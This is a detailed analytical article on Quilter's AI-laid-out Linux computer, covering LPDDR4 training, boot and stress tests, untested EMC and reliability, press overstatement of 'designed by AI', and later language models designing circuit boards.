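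Next, the processor entered USB download mode, in which a permanent program inside the chip waits for another computer to send it code to run. This mode needs a steady clock, a reset signal and a working USB connection, so a broken trace to the crystal would leave the chip unresponsive. A mismatch of a few millimetres in the lengths of the USB traces hardly matters, because at USB 2.0's top speed of 480 million bits per second, one bit lasts 2.1 nanoseconds and stretches over about 31 centimetres of trace.

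Jordan and his colleague then flashed the computer, streaming a complete Linux system over USB into the 32 GB storage chip. The LPDDR4 memory must already have worked during this step, although Quilter describes its start-up as part of the next stage, the first normal boot. To flash this processor, the tool first sends a small loader to the processor's internal memory, and the loader has to get the external LPDDR4 memory working before a larger program can write to storage.

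Flashing also tests the traces to the storage chip. The Hacker News commenter rasz had complained that Quilter's software left these traces unmatched in length, but they carry data at a much lower rate than the main memory's traces. Even in the fastest mode of this type of storage, a bit lasts 2.5 nanoseconds, and an extra centimetre of trace would delay it by less than 3% of that.

In a normal boot, the processor reads a bootloader called U-Boot from storage. The bootloader sets up the memory again and starts Linux. Quilter reports that the memory ran at its full 3 billion transfers per second and that both storage chips started normally. Linux then loads a driver for each device it expects to find. Linux usually still boots if an audio or camera connection is broken, but the log shows a warning or the device doesn't respond. Quilter saw no warnings. The system showed a login prompt, accepted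 a login and expanded its file system to fill the storage chip.

A boot tests only the connections that the software uses. The NXP processor supports boundary scan, in which test equipment controls the chip's pins directly to look for broken or shorted connections. Quilter doesn't mention a boundary scan in its account of the first power-up.

### How the memory adjusts itself to the board

According to Quilter, this kind of memory doesn't normally work on the first version of a board. It also corrects for its own layout more than any other part of the computer does, through a procedure called training.

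Each bit on a data line lasts only 333 picoseconds, and the receiving chip has to read it while the voltage is steady, timed by the group's strobe signal. Designers can't calculate the exact moment in advance, partly because the chips vary. Inside an LPDDR4 chip, the strobe takes 200 to 800 picoseconds longer than the data to reach the circuits that store the data. That range is nearly two bits wide, so a fixed setting wouldn't work reliably even on a perfect board.

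A small controller in the processor's memory interface therefore measures the timing each time the computer starts. It aligns the command lines and then the strobes with the clock. For each data line, it sends a known pattern at different delays, records which delays return the pattern correctly, and uses the middle of the working range. It also varies the reference voltage, the threshold that separates a 0 from a 1.

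Here are three imaginary data lines. Each step is one sixteenth of a bit, or about 21 picoseconds, and # marks a delay at which the pattern came back correctly.

```
step      0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15
line A    .  .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  .  .
line B    .  .  .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  .
line C    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

Line B is the same as line A except that its trace is 3 millimetres longer, so its bits arrive one step later. The controller reads A at step 8 and B at step 9. Both lines then have five working steps on either side, so the extra length doesn't reduce B's timing margin.

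Training would also correct the 18-picosecond strobe error from ignoring vias. Training is one reason chip makers can set quite different limits. Altera's *PCB Design Guidelines* let a data line be up to 68 picoseconds faster or 43 slower than its strobe, on boards with Altera's chips and the same type of memory. NXP's limit is 10 picoseconds. A layout that missed NXP's limit by a few picoseconds would probably still boot, so the successful boot doesn't show that Quilter's boards met it.

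On line C, crosstalk, reflections or a noisy supply have corrupted the signal for most of each bit, and only three delay steps work. The controller can pick the middle one, but it can't widen the working range by changing the delay. The line passes training with one step to spare on each side, and the computer boots.

That may not be enough once the board warms up. The extra delay inside an LPDDR4 chip can change by up to 0.6 picoseconds per degree, so a 40-degree rise can move the right reading point by 24 picoseconds, which is more than one step. Some systems repeat the measurement while they run, which helps with slow drift but not with noise.

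Training can't correct a mismatch between the two wires of a differential pair either, because the controller delays the pair as a single signal. Here both Altera and NXP allow only 1 picosecond between the wires of the clock.

Crosstalk is especially hard to rule out because it depends on the data. A line may work during training and fail later, when all its neighbours switch at once. Altera warns that LPDDR4 is sensitive to crosstalk, particularly on deep layers, where signals run through long vias next to one another. Altera recommends simulating the line most exposed to crosstalk while its neighbours switch.

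If no delay works, training fails and the computer never reaches Linux. A missing connection, a short or a severe reflection could cause this. Quilter acknowledges that training can compensate for small imperfections but not for fundamentally wrong routing. It infers from the clean result that the memory's timing, impedance and vias were within the system's margins. That inference is fair if "within" means only that some margin was left, since line A and line C would both have produced a clean boot.

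A margin test would tell them apart. *READ Eye Diagram for DQ bits*, a plot on Texas Instruments' support forum, shows the result of one on another board. The test checked about 4 million bits per line at each of many combinations of delay and reference voltage. The worst line worked across 69% of a bit's duration, the same width as line A, and across a range of 302 millivolts. Quilter hasn't published such a plot for the Speedrun boards.

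### Camera, browser and Doom

After the first boot, Quilter ran several devices at once. A camera fed pictures into memory, the computer drove a 1080p display, and the engineers logged in over Ethernet and USB and used the graphical desktop. Quilter reports no resets, slowdowns or network stalls, but doesn't say how long the test lasted.

Quilter calls these stress conditions, though they probably stressed the memory only moderately. Its 32 data lines can carry up to 12 gigabytes per second, and refreshing a 1080p picture 60 times a second uses about 0.5 gigabytes per second, or 4%. The camera, processor and graphics add to that. Even a light load tests the timing, because each transfer runs at full speed however busy the memory is. A dedicated memory test would keep the lines busy with difficult patterns and draw more current.

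The network result also doesn't rule out small faults. A remote login needs only a tiny fraction of a gigabit per second, and the network software resends lost data. If the odd route that rasz found on an Ethernet line caused an occasional error, the user wouldn't notice. Counting errors during a long transfer at full speed would be a better test.

Early in the project, Nesterenko had set the more ambitious goal of having the computer run the Chromium browser and join a Google Meet call. In the April 2026 article on firmware, Quilter reports that it can do both. It also runs the games Doom and Quake.

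Getting a desktop and browser running took a lot of programming. NXP's standard software for this processor is meant to demonstrate the chip and includes no ordinary desktop or browser. Quilter installed the GNOME desktop, but the screen flickered because the processor presents its display controller and graphics unit as separate devices, which GNOME treated as two graphics cards. A newer version of GNOME fixed the problem.

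Chromium needed three patches. The main one lets it use the processor's built-in encoder for video calls, because encoding in software was too slow. Another stops Chromium from crashing when it calls a graphics function missing from the driver, and the third adds switches for debugging.

None of these fixes changed the layout. The processor would have the same graphics driver and the same two devices on NXP's own boards, and moving a trace wouldn't have stopped the flicker.

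Software can sometimes hide a layout fault, though, by running the memory more slowly, driving its signals harder or shifting the timing of an Ethernet line. According to Quilter's public code repository, the only bootloader changes were a new logo and a new product name. The changes to the Linux kernel concern the start-up screen and a switch for radios. So the Speedrun boards apparently ran with the memory settings NXP had chosen for its own layout, which is modest evidence in favour of Quilter's layout.

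All About Circuits and others reported that the computer booted Debian, but the system Quilter published in the repository in April is a custom Linux built with Yocto, a standard toolkit for such devices. It uses Debian's format for installing programs. In its own account of the first boot, Quilter says only "Linux".

The published system keeps the processor at full speed and disables sleep. That suits a demonstration, but it does little to test how the boards handle waking up or changing speed, when the current can change abruptly.

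Quilter calls the firmware "the final, most demanding test" of the layout and says none of it would work if the layout had signal or power problems. The second claim is too strong, because a computer with a marginal memory line can run a browser for hours before it fails. Quilter also says that Chromium and Doom test the board's graphics interface and that video calls test the video processor's bus. But the graphics unit and the video encoder are inside the processor chip, according to NXP's product page *i.MX 8M Mini*. The board supplies them with power and memory and has no separate traces for them. The games and the browser therefore mostly test the board's power and memory under different loads, while the camera, display, network and wired audio test other connections.

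### The missing Bluetooth module

The same article says that the computer "streams audio over Bluetooth", although Quilter had left out the wireless module and nothing on the baseboard replaces it. Texas Instruments' *Integrated Power Supply Reference Design for NXP i.MX 8M Mini Processor* (2019) describes a different design for the same baseboard, with a similar module that also carries its own Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

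Quilter doesn't explain this. The engineers may have plugged in a USB adapter or a wireless card. They may have tried the feature on NXP's kit, which has the module and runs the same software. Or the article may just list what the software supports, since the repository includes a package of Bluetooth tools and names no adapter. The SOM had no wireless module, so in any of these cases the Bluetooth audio would not have tested the traces between the processor and such a module. The wired headphone output is a better test of the layout because its audio converter is on the baseboard.

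### What a working computer can still get wrong

In December 2025, Quilter named six kinds of test it still had to do, any of which a board can fail even if it boots: the PCI Express link, heat and power, electromagnetic emissions, signal margins, long-term reliability, and variation across a larger batch.

The computer can boot without a card in its M.2 slot, so a boot doesn't test the PCI Express (PCIe) link to that slot. The processor's one PCIe 2.0 lane carries 5 billion bits per second in each direction, so each bit lasts 200 picoseconds, less than on the memory lines. The signals also cross the connector between the two boards. A card can respond even over a poor link, because PCIe can drop to half speed and resend damaged data, so Quilter's list includes measuring the throughput.

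A processor that runs well for a few minutes on a bench may overheat in a closed case. Heat also raises the resistance of copper by about 0.4% per degree. A power path that loses 17 millivolts at room temperature would lose just over 20 when 50 degrees hotter, more than NXP's limit for the processor cores. Digi's *ConnectCore 8M Mini Performance and Power* reports power consumption in many kinds of use, along with tests of the processor, memory, Wi-Fi and video. This gives an idea of what customers expect from a commercial module with this processor.

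Emissions are the clearest case of a fault that a working computer doesn't reveal. Current flowing around a loop makes the loop a small antenna, and a common estimate of its field in volts per metre is

E = 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ × f² × A × I / r,

where f is the frequency in hertz, A the loop's area in square metres, I the current in amps and r the distance in metres. Take a 5-centimetre trace that runs 5 mils above unbroken ground copper and carries 5 milliamps at 100 megahertz. Its loop has an area of about 0.06 square centimetres and produces roughly 3 microvolts per metre at a distance of 3 metres. If a slot in the ground copper forces the return current on a detour that enlarges the loop to 4 square centimetres, the field rises to about 175. The US limit for home equipment at that frequency is 150. The signal may still arrive perfectly well, but the company couldn't legally sell the product.

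Many human layouts also fail EMC tests. OnTrack Podcast's *70% of PCBs Fail EMC Testing and AI Is Making It Worse* (2026) puts the failure rate close to 70%. The design-software company Altium produces the podcast and promotes its own product in the episode as a way to catch these problems early, so the figure may be too high.

Long-term tests look for rare errors and wear. If a weak memory line crashed the computer once every 100 hours on average, a one-hour demonstration would still have a 99% chance of finishing without a crash. Repeated heating and cooling strain vias and solder joints, and a crack may take months to appear.

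Copies of the same board also differ, because etching and plating are never perfectly uniform. Quilter says multiple SOMs and baseboards behaved consistently but doesn't say how many. If there were five, for example, a defect affecting 45% of copies would have had a 5% chance of appearing in none of them.

Quilter doesn't seem to have published results from any of these six tests. None of the first five articles in its series contains the measurements. The fifth, from April 2026, is labeled part five of five and covers only software. The page for the second article now lists seven parts but doesn't give titles for the sixth or seventh.

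### How much a single success shows

Quilter estimates that only about 10% of first versions work correctly. If the two boards are treated as independent, that rate implies about a 1% chance that both would work the first time. In its press release, which I-Connect007 printed as *Quilter Unveils World’s First Computer Designed by AI*, the company also calls a successful first boot rare and says that projects usually plan for several respins.

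That standard doesn't fit a proven circuit, though, because the 10% figure also reflects faults in schematics and parts, which Quilter had largely ruled out with its earlier boards. If 90 of 100 ordinary first versions fail but only, say, 30 have layout faults, about 70% of new layouts for proven circuits would work.

"Work correctly" may also mean more than booting. If about 70% of boards fail their emissions tests, no more than about 30% can pass everything the first time, even if they all boot. The Speedrun boards haven't been through emissions testing, at least publicly.

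Even with the right baseline, one computer provides little evidence about how often the method works. If the true success rate were below 5%, a single success would be less than 5% likely, so one success rules out those rates with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 6%. If the two boards count as separate successes, the chance of both working is p², where p is the success rate. That equals 5% when p is about 22%, which becomes the new lower limit. In general, the lower limit after n successes in a row is 0.05^(1/n).

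| Successes in a row | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

Counting two successes is somewhat generous, because the calculation assumes independent attempts. The same engineers prepared and cleaned up both boards, which came from the same NXP design. Extra copies of the boards don't add independent attempts, since they repeat the same two layouts.

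The true rate could still be high despite the low limits. An engineer who knows the physics, reads the files and sees a careful cleanup has good reason to expect a rate much higher than 22%. But that expectation rests more on the inspection and the cleanup than on the boot, and it applies to layouts that Quilter's own staff finished. In an article about test boards for chips, Quilter itself warns that a successful pilot shows suitability only for the board and constraints tested.

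Quilter could provide a much better estimate by publishing how many of its customers' layouts have gone to a factory and how many of those needed a respin because of the layout. A few dozen cases would be more informative than any further demonstration on the Speedrun computer.

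## December 2025 to spring 2026: the announcement, the headlines and the objections

On 7 November 2025 Quilter published posts about the computer, then called Project 27. In one, Quilter's founder, Sergiy Nesterenko, warned designers that the software has limits and takes skill to use well. He said the team had decided to "directly re-create" NXP's reference design and keep its schematic.

Quilter claimed much more on the early project page. It titled the page "Project 27: The First Computer Designed by AI" and, under the heading "What the AI Actually Built," listed placement and routing as "Fully automated by Quilter AI." That doesn't match Quilter's account of the layout runs, in which engineers copied the SOM's placement from NXP and drew part of its fanout.

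### The press release

On 10 December Quilter announced "the world's first computer designed by artificial intelligence" in a press release that I-Connect007 carried. In the next sentence it made the narrower claim that one engineer had "completed the layout," going from a schematic to factory-ready files in less than a week. A careful reader could infer that the schematic already existed, but Quilter didn't say whose it was. It said only that it had based the design around a widely used NXP processor, which is also true of many products with original circuits. In an article on its website, dated the day before, Quilter said that the whole circuit came from NXP.

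The release also overstated how much the software did on its own. Quilter wrote that the software had completed 98% of "the placement, routing, and physics validation," but 98% is the share of connections it routed. It placed only about 60% of the parts.

Quilter also claimed that an engineer with its software could produce 52 designs a year, while a whole team typically produces four. At the Speedrun rate, that engineer would spend 38.5 hours a week cleaning up layouts, leaving almost no time to prepare the next board or test the last one. An engineer might manage 52 smaller boards a year, but it wouldn't be fair to compare those with a team's four big ones.

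Nesterenko called the project "the compiler moment for hardware." A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run.

### How the story grew in the press

VentureBeat, which had interviewed Nesterenko and the investor Tony Fadell, published its article the same day under the headline *Quilter's AI just designed an 843‑part Linux computer* (Nuñez, 2025). The article explains that engineers first draw a schematic, then a specialist does the layout, which is the step Quilter automates. It also reports Fadell's prediction that the technology would eventually extend to schematics, implying that it hadn't yet. But VentureBeat credited the AI in its first sentence with designing "a fully functional Linux computer in one week."

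By 16 December Tom's Hardware had retold the story in an article that also appeared on 3DTested as *AI-designed Linux computer with 843 components boots on first attempt*. The article was fairly cautious about the AI's role, saying that it "facilitated the design" of the computer, but it confused the AI's work with people's. VentureBeat had described setup, execution and cleanup as the three phases of working with Quilter's software, with people doing the first and last. Tom's Hardware described them as the old manual process and said the AI could handle all three. This probably came from Fadell's remark that users who want to say "just do it for me" can do so.

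TechRadar, citing Tom's Hardware, then wrote that the AI had handled the cleanup. Quilter's engineers had done that work in 38.5 hours, and the same TechRadar article reported the 38.5 hours of human work.

The amount of work attributed to the week also grew. Tech Edition's *AI designs a Linux computer with 843 parts in a single week* included the time needed to conceive the machine. The table shows what was done in about a week, according to different accounts.

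| Account | Starting point | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Press release in I-Connect007 | Schematic | Files ready for the factory |
| Nijhawan, All About Circuits | Schematic | Layout ready for fabrication |
| VentureBeat | Schematic | Fabricated boards |
| TechRadar | Start of design | Assembled computer |
| Tech Edition | Conception | Assembled computer |
| SlashGear | Concept | Running computer |

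Only the first two accounts are realistic, and only if the engineers had already prepared the files, since manufacturing alone took at least six days. The last two are the least accurate, because NXP's engineers had conceived this computer years earlier.

SlashGear also got the order of events wrong, writing that engineers cleaned up the design after the boards were fabricated and assembled. Cleanup changes the layout files, so doing it then would have meant making new boards. The mistake implies that the software's raw layout booted before anyone had edited it, but the raw SOM layout was missing about 40 connections, and Quilter doesn't report ever building it.

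SlashGear was clearer than most about the human role, though. It said that a human engineer had defined the schematic and chosen all the parts, but it didn't mention that this had happened at NXP.

The trade press wasn't consistently more careful than the general technology sites. Nijhawan's January article for All About Circuits was headlined "For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer." In it, he attributed the "first" claim to Quilter and described the week accurately, but he also wrote that the software had automatically handled component grouping and escape routing. People had grouped the components and done some of the escape routing by hand. In *AI Autonomously Designs a Working Computer*, AtlasPCBEngineering credited the AI with placement as well as routing, including for the memory, but the memory is on the SOM, where the software placed nothing.

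PCD&F was more accurate, reporting that Quilter had used AI tools to create the circuit-board design for a computer. Electronics Lab's *Engineer Designs a Computer in One Week With Quilter’s “Physics-Driven” AI* credited the design to an engineer in its headline but called the layout "fully autonomous" in the text.

### Whether the software designed the computer

On Hacker News, whynotmaybe posted the story under the title *Linux computer with 843 components designed by AI boots on first attempt*. Nancyminusone asked whether "designed by AI" this time meant that the software had started from a complete schematic with every part specified, a rough block diagram with the freedom to choose parts, or a one-line request for a Linux board. Nancyminusone correctly guessed the first. Thomascountz then found the passage in which Quilter explains that it kept NXP's schematic. As far as thomascountz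 could tell, the tool had routed a board from an existing schematic and "did not 'design' the computer."

"Routed" is a little unfair, since the software also placed more than 500 parts on the baseboard. The rest of the objection is correct.

Reader comments on Slashdot's *Dual-PCB Linux Computer With 843 Components Designed By AI* show how the headline misled people. One reader wondered whether 843 parts was more or fewer than a human design would need. NXP's engineers, rather than the software, had chosen nearly all of the parts, so a person laying out the same circuit would have used the same number. Another reader called the story a "lie by misdirection" because it implied that the AI had started from scratch.

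Others on Slashdot defended the project. One commenter argued that chip makers publish reference designs for engineers to copy, and that hardly anyone designs a board without using them. Another pointed out that even copying a board design can take a lot of effort.

Industry usage also supports the word "designed." Companies pay specialists for months of layout work, and the industry calls them PCB designers. Ben Jordan, who prepared the Speedrun boards, is a certified advanced PCB designer. Fadell used the word in the same way in the press release when he said that the best boards "are still designed by humans, track by track." If a person had laid out these two boards from NXP's schematic, few engineers would have objected to saying that person designed them. Quilter had also disclosed, in both November and December, that the schematic was NXP's.

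This is a good defence of the claim that AI designed the boards, at least in large part. It is a weaker defence of the claim that AI designed the computer, because nobody would credit a layout specialist with the whole machine. Nesterenko's comparison with compilers has the same problem, since programmers rely on compilers but don't say that a compiler designed their program. Quilter's blog was open about the schematic, but many more people probably saw the headline.

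"Designing a computer" can refer to several different jobs. The table shows who did each of them here.

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding what the computer should do | NXP's engineers; Quilter decided which computer to copy |
| Designing the circuit | NXP's engineers; Quilter replaced a couple of connectors and left out the wireless module |
| Designing the boards' geometry | Quilter's software did much of it; people did the floor plan, the SOM's placement, part of its fanout, and the cleanup |
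| Designing the chips | NXP and other chip makers |

The software therefore did a large part of one job and none of the other three. A Hacker News commenter, free_bip, suggested "Designed with AI, not by AI," and Hackers' Pub's *Linux computer designed with AI boots on first attempt* also uses "with." That wording is better, but readers still can't tell from it which job the AI helped with.

One Slashdot commenter thought layout was the wrong place to look for a breakthrough. The commenter argued that engineering a product is mostly finding out what you don't know, and that a late discovery can set off an "avalanche" of changes in the schematic and layout. The commenter thought an AI that could handle the high-level design as well as the schematic and layout would be "a game-changer." Project Speedrun avoided nearly all of this uncertainty by starting from a finished product.

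Under the Tom's Hardware article, a reader called Conor Stewart objected to the first-boot claim, pointing out that a board can work the first time even if it is the thousandth attempt. Another reader, bit_user, replied that this was the first board Quilter had made. In fact, Quilter had already built both boards from the human layout, and its software had laid out the SOM repeatedly over many nights. But Quilter reports no earlier failed boards made from the software's layout, so "first try" is accurate for the manufactured boards.

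### The claim to be first

Whether this was the first computer designed by AI also depends on which work counts as design. SlashGear noted that AI had already helped design a CPU. It didn't name the CPU, but may have meant one that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2023. Their program took less than five hours to work out the processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The manufactured chip ran Linux at roughly the speed of an Intel 80486SX from 1991.

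This program created the logic of a processor, which carries out a computer's instructions. That is much closer to what most people would understand by an AI designing a computer, although a complete computer also needs memory, a power supply and a board.

NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, also claimed a world first for Chip Chat, a project in which its researchers designed a chip through conversations with a language model and then had it manufactured. Here too, the AI contributed to the circuit itself.

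Two of Quilter's own earlier boards were also small computers with a processor and memory. One was the Arduino copy it made a few years earlier. The other, the QSP32 Solar Boost, appeared in Quilter's *Bring-up begins!* (2024). It measures 43 by 28 millimetres, charges a battery from a solar panel, and has a sensor for temperature, humidity and pressure. Its ESP32-C3 chip is a microcontroller, which combines a processor and memory. According to Quilter, the software laid out the board "without human intervention," a claim the company could not make about the Speedrun boards 15 months later.

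The claim holds if "computer" means a machine that can run a desktop operating system and "designed" means that software did most of the layout, because none of these earlier cases meets both conditions. By that standard the baseboard is the novelty, since with classic autorouters people placed the components.

Quilter later changed some of its wording and now calls the machine "The First Computer Designed by Physics-Driven AI" on its project page. The extra words make the claim harder to dispute but no more informative, since "physics-driven AI" is Quilter's description of its own product. The company also softened "Fully automated by Quilter AI" to "Placed and routed by Quilter."

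Elsewhere Quilter used the old and new wordings side by side. In its review of the year on 28 December, it called the project a snapshot of "AI-assisted PCB design," below a picture that still carried the claim to be first. Its April 2026 article on the firmware has "AI-Laid-out Computer" in the title, probably the most accurate short description the company has used, but still has "AI-designed computer" in the text.

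### The design files and the live session

Readers can settle much of the argument over who did what by checking the design files, which Quilter released for both boards as input, raw output and final version. The SOM's input file should show the parts already in position, which is enough to disprove "Fully automated." Comparing the three versions shows what the software added and what people changed afterwards. Quilter invites engineers to judge the files by their own standards. It is to the company's credit that it published the raw output, which exposed it to criticism like rasz's.

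The files can't show how long any of the work took, so readers can't use them to confirm the 38.5 hours of cleanup. On the same page, Quilter calls those hours "end-to-end" work.

Quilter then announced that Jordan would power up the computer live for an online audience on 26 March 2026. It promised "No slides. No demo. No edits." and said it would deal with any problems in real time.

According to the programme, Jordan would first run an NXP SOM on Quilter's baseboard, then Quilter's SOM on an NXP baseboard, and then put Quilter's two boards together. He would also measure the power supplies, load the firmware with NXP's factory tools, and boot Linux to a desktop.

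The programme also includes "working NXP copies from Sierra," apparently the boards Quilter had built from the human layout. The company had left these out of its press release. If Sierra Circuits made both these boards and the ones laid out by AI, any difference in how they worked couldn't be due to using different manufacturers.

A live boot is harder to fake than an edited video. But Quilter had already booted this design by early November 2025, so another success would mostly confirm that the result was repeatable. The power measurements could have added more, since Quilter had listed detailed power tests as remaining work.

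Quilter doesn't seem to have published an account of the session, and the trade press doesn't seem to have covered it. The company's firmware article, published eleven days later, doesn't mention it. AtlasPCBEngineering reported a successful power-on in *Quilter Project Speedrun*, but was summarizing results Quilter had published and may have meant the original boot. The lack of coverage is only weak evidence of a problem, because a second boot of the same computer wasn't very newsworthy by late March.

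## September to November 2026: general-purpose AI models design boards

When Quilter announced the Speedrun computer in December 2025, Nesterenko said that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, didn't apply to circuit-board layout. At the time they could do very little of it. *Making Claude a Better Electrical Engineer*, published the same week, describes how Anthropic had been training Claude with Diode Computers, a Brooklyn firm that designs and manufactures circuit boards. They were working on a step before layout, drafting a reference design for a chip, which shows the supporting parts the chip needs and how to connect them. Claude still missed details in chips' datasheets and misread example schematics.

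Ur Rehman, who works at Diode, explains how the company made this easier for a language model. Its engineers describe a circuit in a programming language called Zener instead of drawing it, and software turns the code into a schematic and a project for KiCad, the free board-design program. Simulations run automatically, so if Claude proposes a filter that doesn't meet its specification, Claude gets the measured numbers and tries again. Claude produced about 250 reference designs this way in two weeks. In layout, it mostly made suggestions, such as placing capacitors near the pins they serve. Engineers still approved every design.

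### GPT-6 Astra lays out a board in KiCad

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model with a video of the model laying out a circuit board. Astra started from a finished schematic, as Quilter's software does. It operated KiCad through its ordinary windows and menus, placing the parts and then routing the copper. Quilter reported a few days later that the clip lasts 15 seconds and condenses a run of 2 minutes and 54 seconds. OpenAI called the result a "manufacturable PCB."

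OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents electrical engineering as one of several demonstrations of computer use, alongside game development and everyday office work. According to a footnote, the clips are edited excerpts. The post's long tables of test results include nothing on board layout.

"Manufacturable" is a weak claim, because a factory will make any board whose geometry obeys its rules. The temperature-sensor board would be manufacturable even with its capacitor at the wrong end. As Quilter pointed out, neither the video nor the post shows whether Astra's board would work. The short run also suggests a small board, as Quilter's software ran for 27 hours on the Speedrun baseboard.

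One copy of the clip had more than 800,000 views within days. On the KiCad forum, a user joked that a lot of people had just learned what an autorouter is. The joke is a little unfair, since Astra also placed the parts, which classic autorouters couldn't do. The user who started the discussion already used language models connected to KiCad and found them reasonably capable at ordinary boards, very poor with fast signals, and weak on the densest boards.

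In *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, Posch (2026) wondered whether the demonstration worked only under controlled conditions. Posch accepted that an AI-designed prototype could be a useful shortcut for a one-off project. But most products have to cope with unusual conditions, and several engineers check and test them before a production run.

Some people were already ordering such prototypes. *Home Hardware, Part 1* (jessfraz, 2026) describes how a programmer designed boards for a smart home with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and stepped in where it got stuck. The first two boards on order were a Bluetooth sensor hub and a small display. A commenter on Posch's article reported that three modest boards designed with AI had all worked the first time.

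### Quilter's case against language models

Quilter replied to the video on 8 September. It called the demonstration a milestone and the best any AI lab had given of a model operating electronics software, but argued that language models were still badly suited to layout because of how they work. Quilter sells a competing product, and acknowledged that readers should weigh its self-published results as carefully as anyone else's.

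Its first argument is that placement and routing are one problem, because nobody can judge a placement without trying to route it. Astra placed everything before routing it, as people did with classic autorouters. This is a fair criticism of a three-minute run, but not a lasting limit, because a model can look at the connections that failed, move some parts and route again, as human designers do. Quilter's own software also seems to finish each placement before routing it, but it can do this for hundreds of candidates and compare them.

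Quilter also argues that an early trace can block later ones and that a language model can't learn how its third move affected its three-hundredth. Quilter's evidence that routing is hard to undo is an engineer's remark about its own router, which can't really backtrack. A model working in KiCad, however, can delete a trace and redraw it elsewhere.

The second argument is that good training data is scarce. Most public board designs are hobby projects, since companies keep their best work secret. A model also needs examples of mistakes and how engineers fixed them, but complete records of these are rare. Programmers can find out in seconds whether code runs, but finding out whether a board works takes weeks and a factory order.

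This obstacle is less serious because language models don't learn only by imitating published designs. AI labs also use reinforcement learning, Quilter's own method, and OpenAI lists it among the foundations of Astra. A lab can give a model thousands of schematics, let it attempt the layouts, and score them automatically. A failed attempt then takes some computing time but doesn't require ordering a board from a factory. Quilter solved the problem of slow feedback this way, and a larger company could copy the idea. Labs can also work with specialists to get better examples. Diode's 250 reference designs contributed to Claude's training, although these were circuits, not layouts.

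Quilter's third argument is that language models are bad at spatial reasoning. The company cites GeoGramBench, a test in which all 19 models scored below 50% on the hardest geometry problems. *PCB-Bench*, a test about circuit boards, also found substantial gaps in models' ability to reason about where parts go. Both papers are from ICLR 2026, an AI conference held in the spring, so the models they tested were older than Astra.

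Newer models do better on at least some geometry. In BenchCAD, a model sees pictures of a three-dimensional object and writes code to recreate it. OpenAI reports a score of 95.9% for Astra and 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model. As Quilter points out, BenchCAD tests mechanical shapes and not board layout, but the scores make a general weakness in geometry less likely.

The fourth argument is that a language model produces text one piece at a time, a process that doesn't calculate how a circuit will behave. The model can call a solver, but it then has to interpret the result and translate it into a copper layout.

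Quilter's neural network doesn't calculate impedance either. Quilter uses a commercial solver for that, and another company could connect the same kind of tool to a language model. Some checks don't need a solver. If a board file puts a chip's power pin at (20.0, 15.0) and the capacitor's pin at (21.2, 15.5), in millimetres, the distance between them is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 millimetres. A language model can write a short program that calculates this distance for every capacitor on a board. Crosstalk and radio emissions are much harder to calculate.

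*Home Hardware Part Two*, by jessfraz, gives a small example of a model using such a tool correctly. The model used a manufacturer's online calculator to find the right width for a trace that carries a radio signal to an antenna. The people checking its answer thought the ground copper was on the second inner layer, because they could see that layer's colour in KiCad, and they argued about the thickness for some time. But there was also ground copper on the first inner layer, directly under the trace, and the model's answer was right.

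The mistake would have mattered because a trace has to be about twice as wide if the ground copper is twice as deep. This is one trace on one board, but it involved both steps that Quilter expected to go wrong.

Quilter takes AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, as its example of how to combine learning with exact calculation. A neural network trained on 100 million artificial examples suggested steps, and a separate program checked that each was valid. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from mathematical olympiads, compared with 10 for the best earlier system. But its specialized design soon lost its advantage. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that general-purpose language models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the geometry problem, without a separate deduction program.

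Quilter's strongest argument is that its software tries hundreds of layouts and ranks them, while Astra produced one. Running Astra many times would help only if there were a good way to choose the best result. The cost of the runs may not be prohibitive, however. If each attempt at a large board took a million tokens (pieces of text) of output, a hundred attempts would cost $5,000 at OpenAI's listed price of $50 per million, plus the cost of the input. That is still far below the $42,800 assumed earlier for laying out the Speedrun boards by hand.

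Quilter cited Project Speedrun, then nine months old, as evidence of what its own software could do. The new router Quilter released that month was still limited to small boards.

### Three devices designed by Claude

In November a language model did much more than layout. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that the company, again working with Diode Computers, asked its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to design a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. All three prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry.

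The requests were short. Rhodes (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field*, describes the one for the speakerphone. It called for a puck that plugs into a computer over USB-C, with microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna made from the board's own copper. (The "Higgs Field" in the headline has nothing to do with the project.)

From this, Claude wrote a specification, drew the schematic, chose and placed the parts, and routed the board. It also designed a 3D-printable case and wrote the firmware, the software that runs on the device. Human engineers followed Claude's instructions to assemble the prototypes and run the firmware.

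The antenna is one reason layout was hard here even without fast memory. Bluetooth's radio waves are about 12 centimetres long, and a common board antenna is a strip about a quarter of that length, or somewhat less because the board material slows the waves. The schematic shows the antenna only as a symbol, but its shape on the board determines how well it works, and ground copper too close to it can ruin its range. A speakerphone with a bad antenna might still pass a test on a desk with the other device half a metre away.

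Claude also changed the circuit to make the layout easier. On the speakerphone, it moved some signals to different pins of a chip, which relieved congestion and freed space, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026).

The temperature-sensor board, where the data and clock traces had to cross, shows why this helps. Someone designing both ends of the cable could swap the connector's pins so that both traces fit on one layer. Many pins on a modern microcontroller can be swapped in a similar way, as long as the firmware assigns each signal to the right pin. Claude was also writing the firmware, so it could change both the board and the firmware.

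Quilter's software could not change pin assignments on the Speedrun boards, because the schematic was fixed. A system that designs both the circuit and the board can solve a routing problem by changing pin assignments, placement and routing together.

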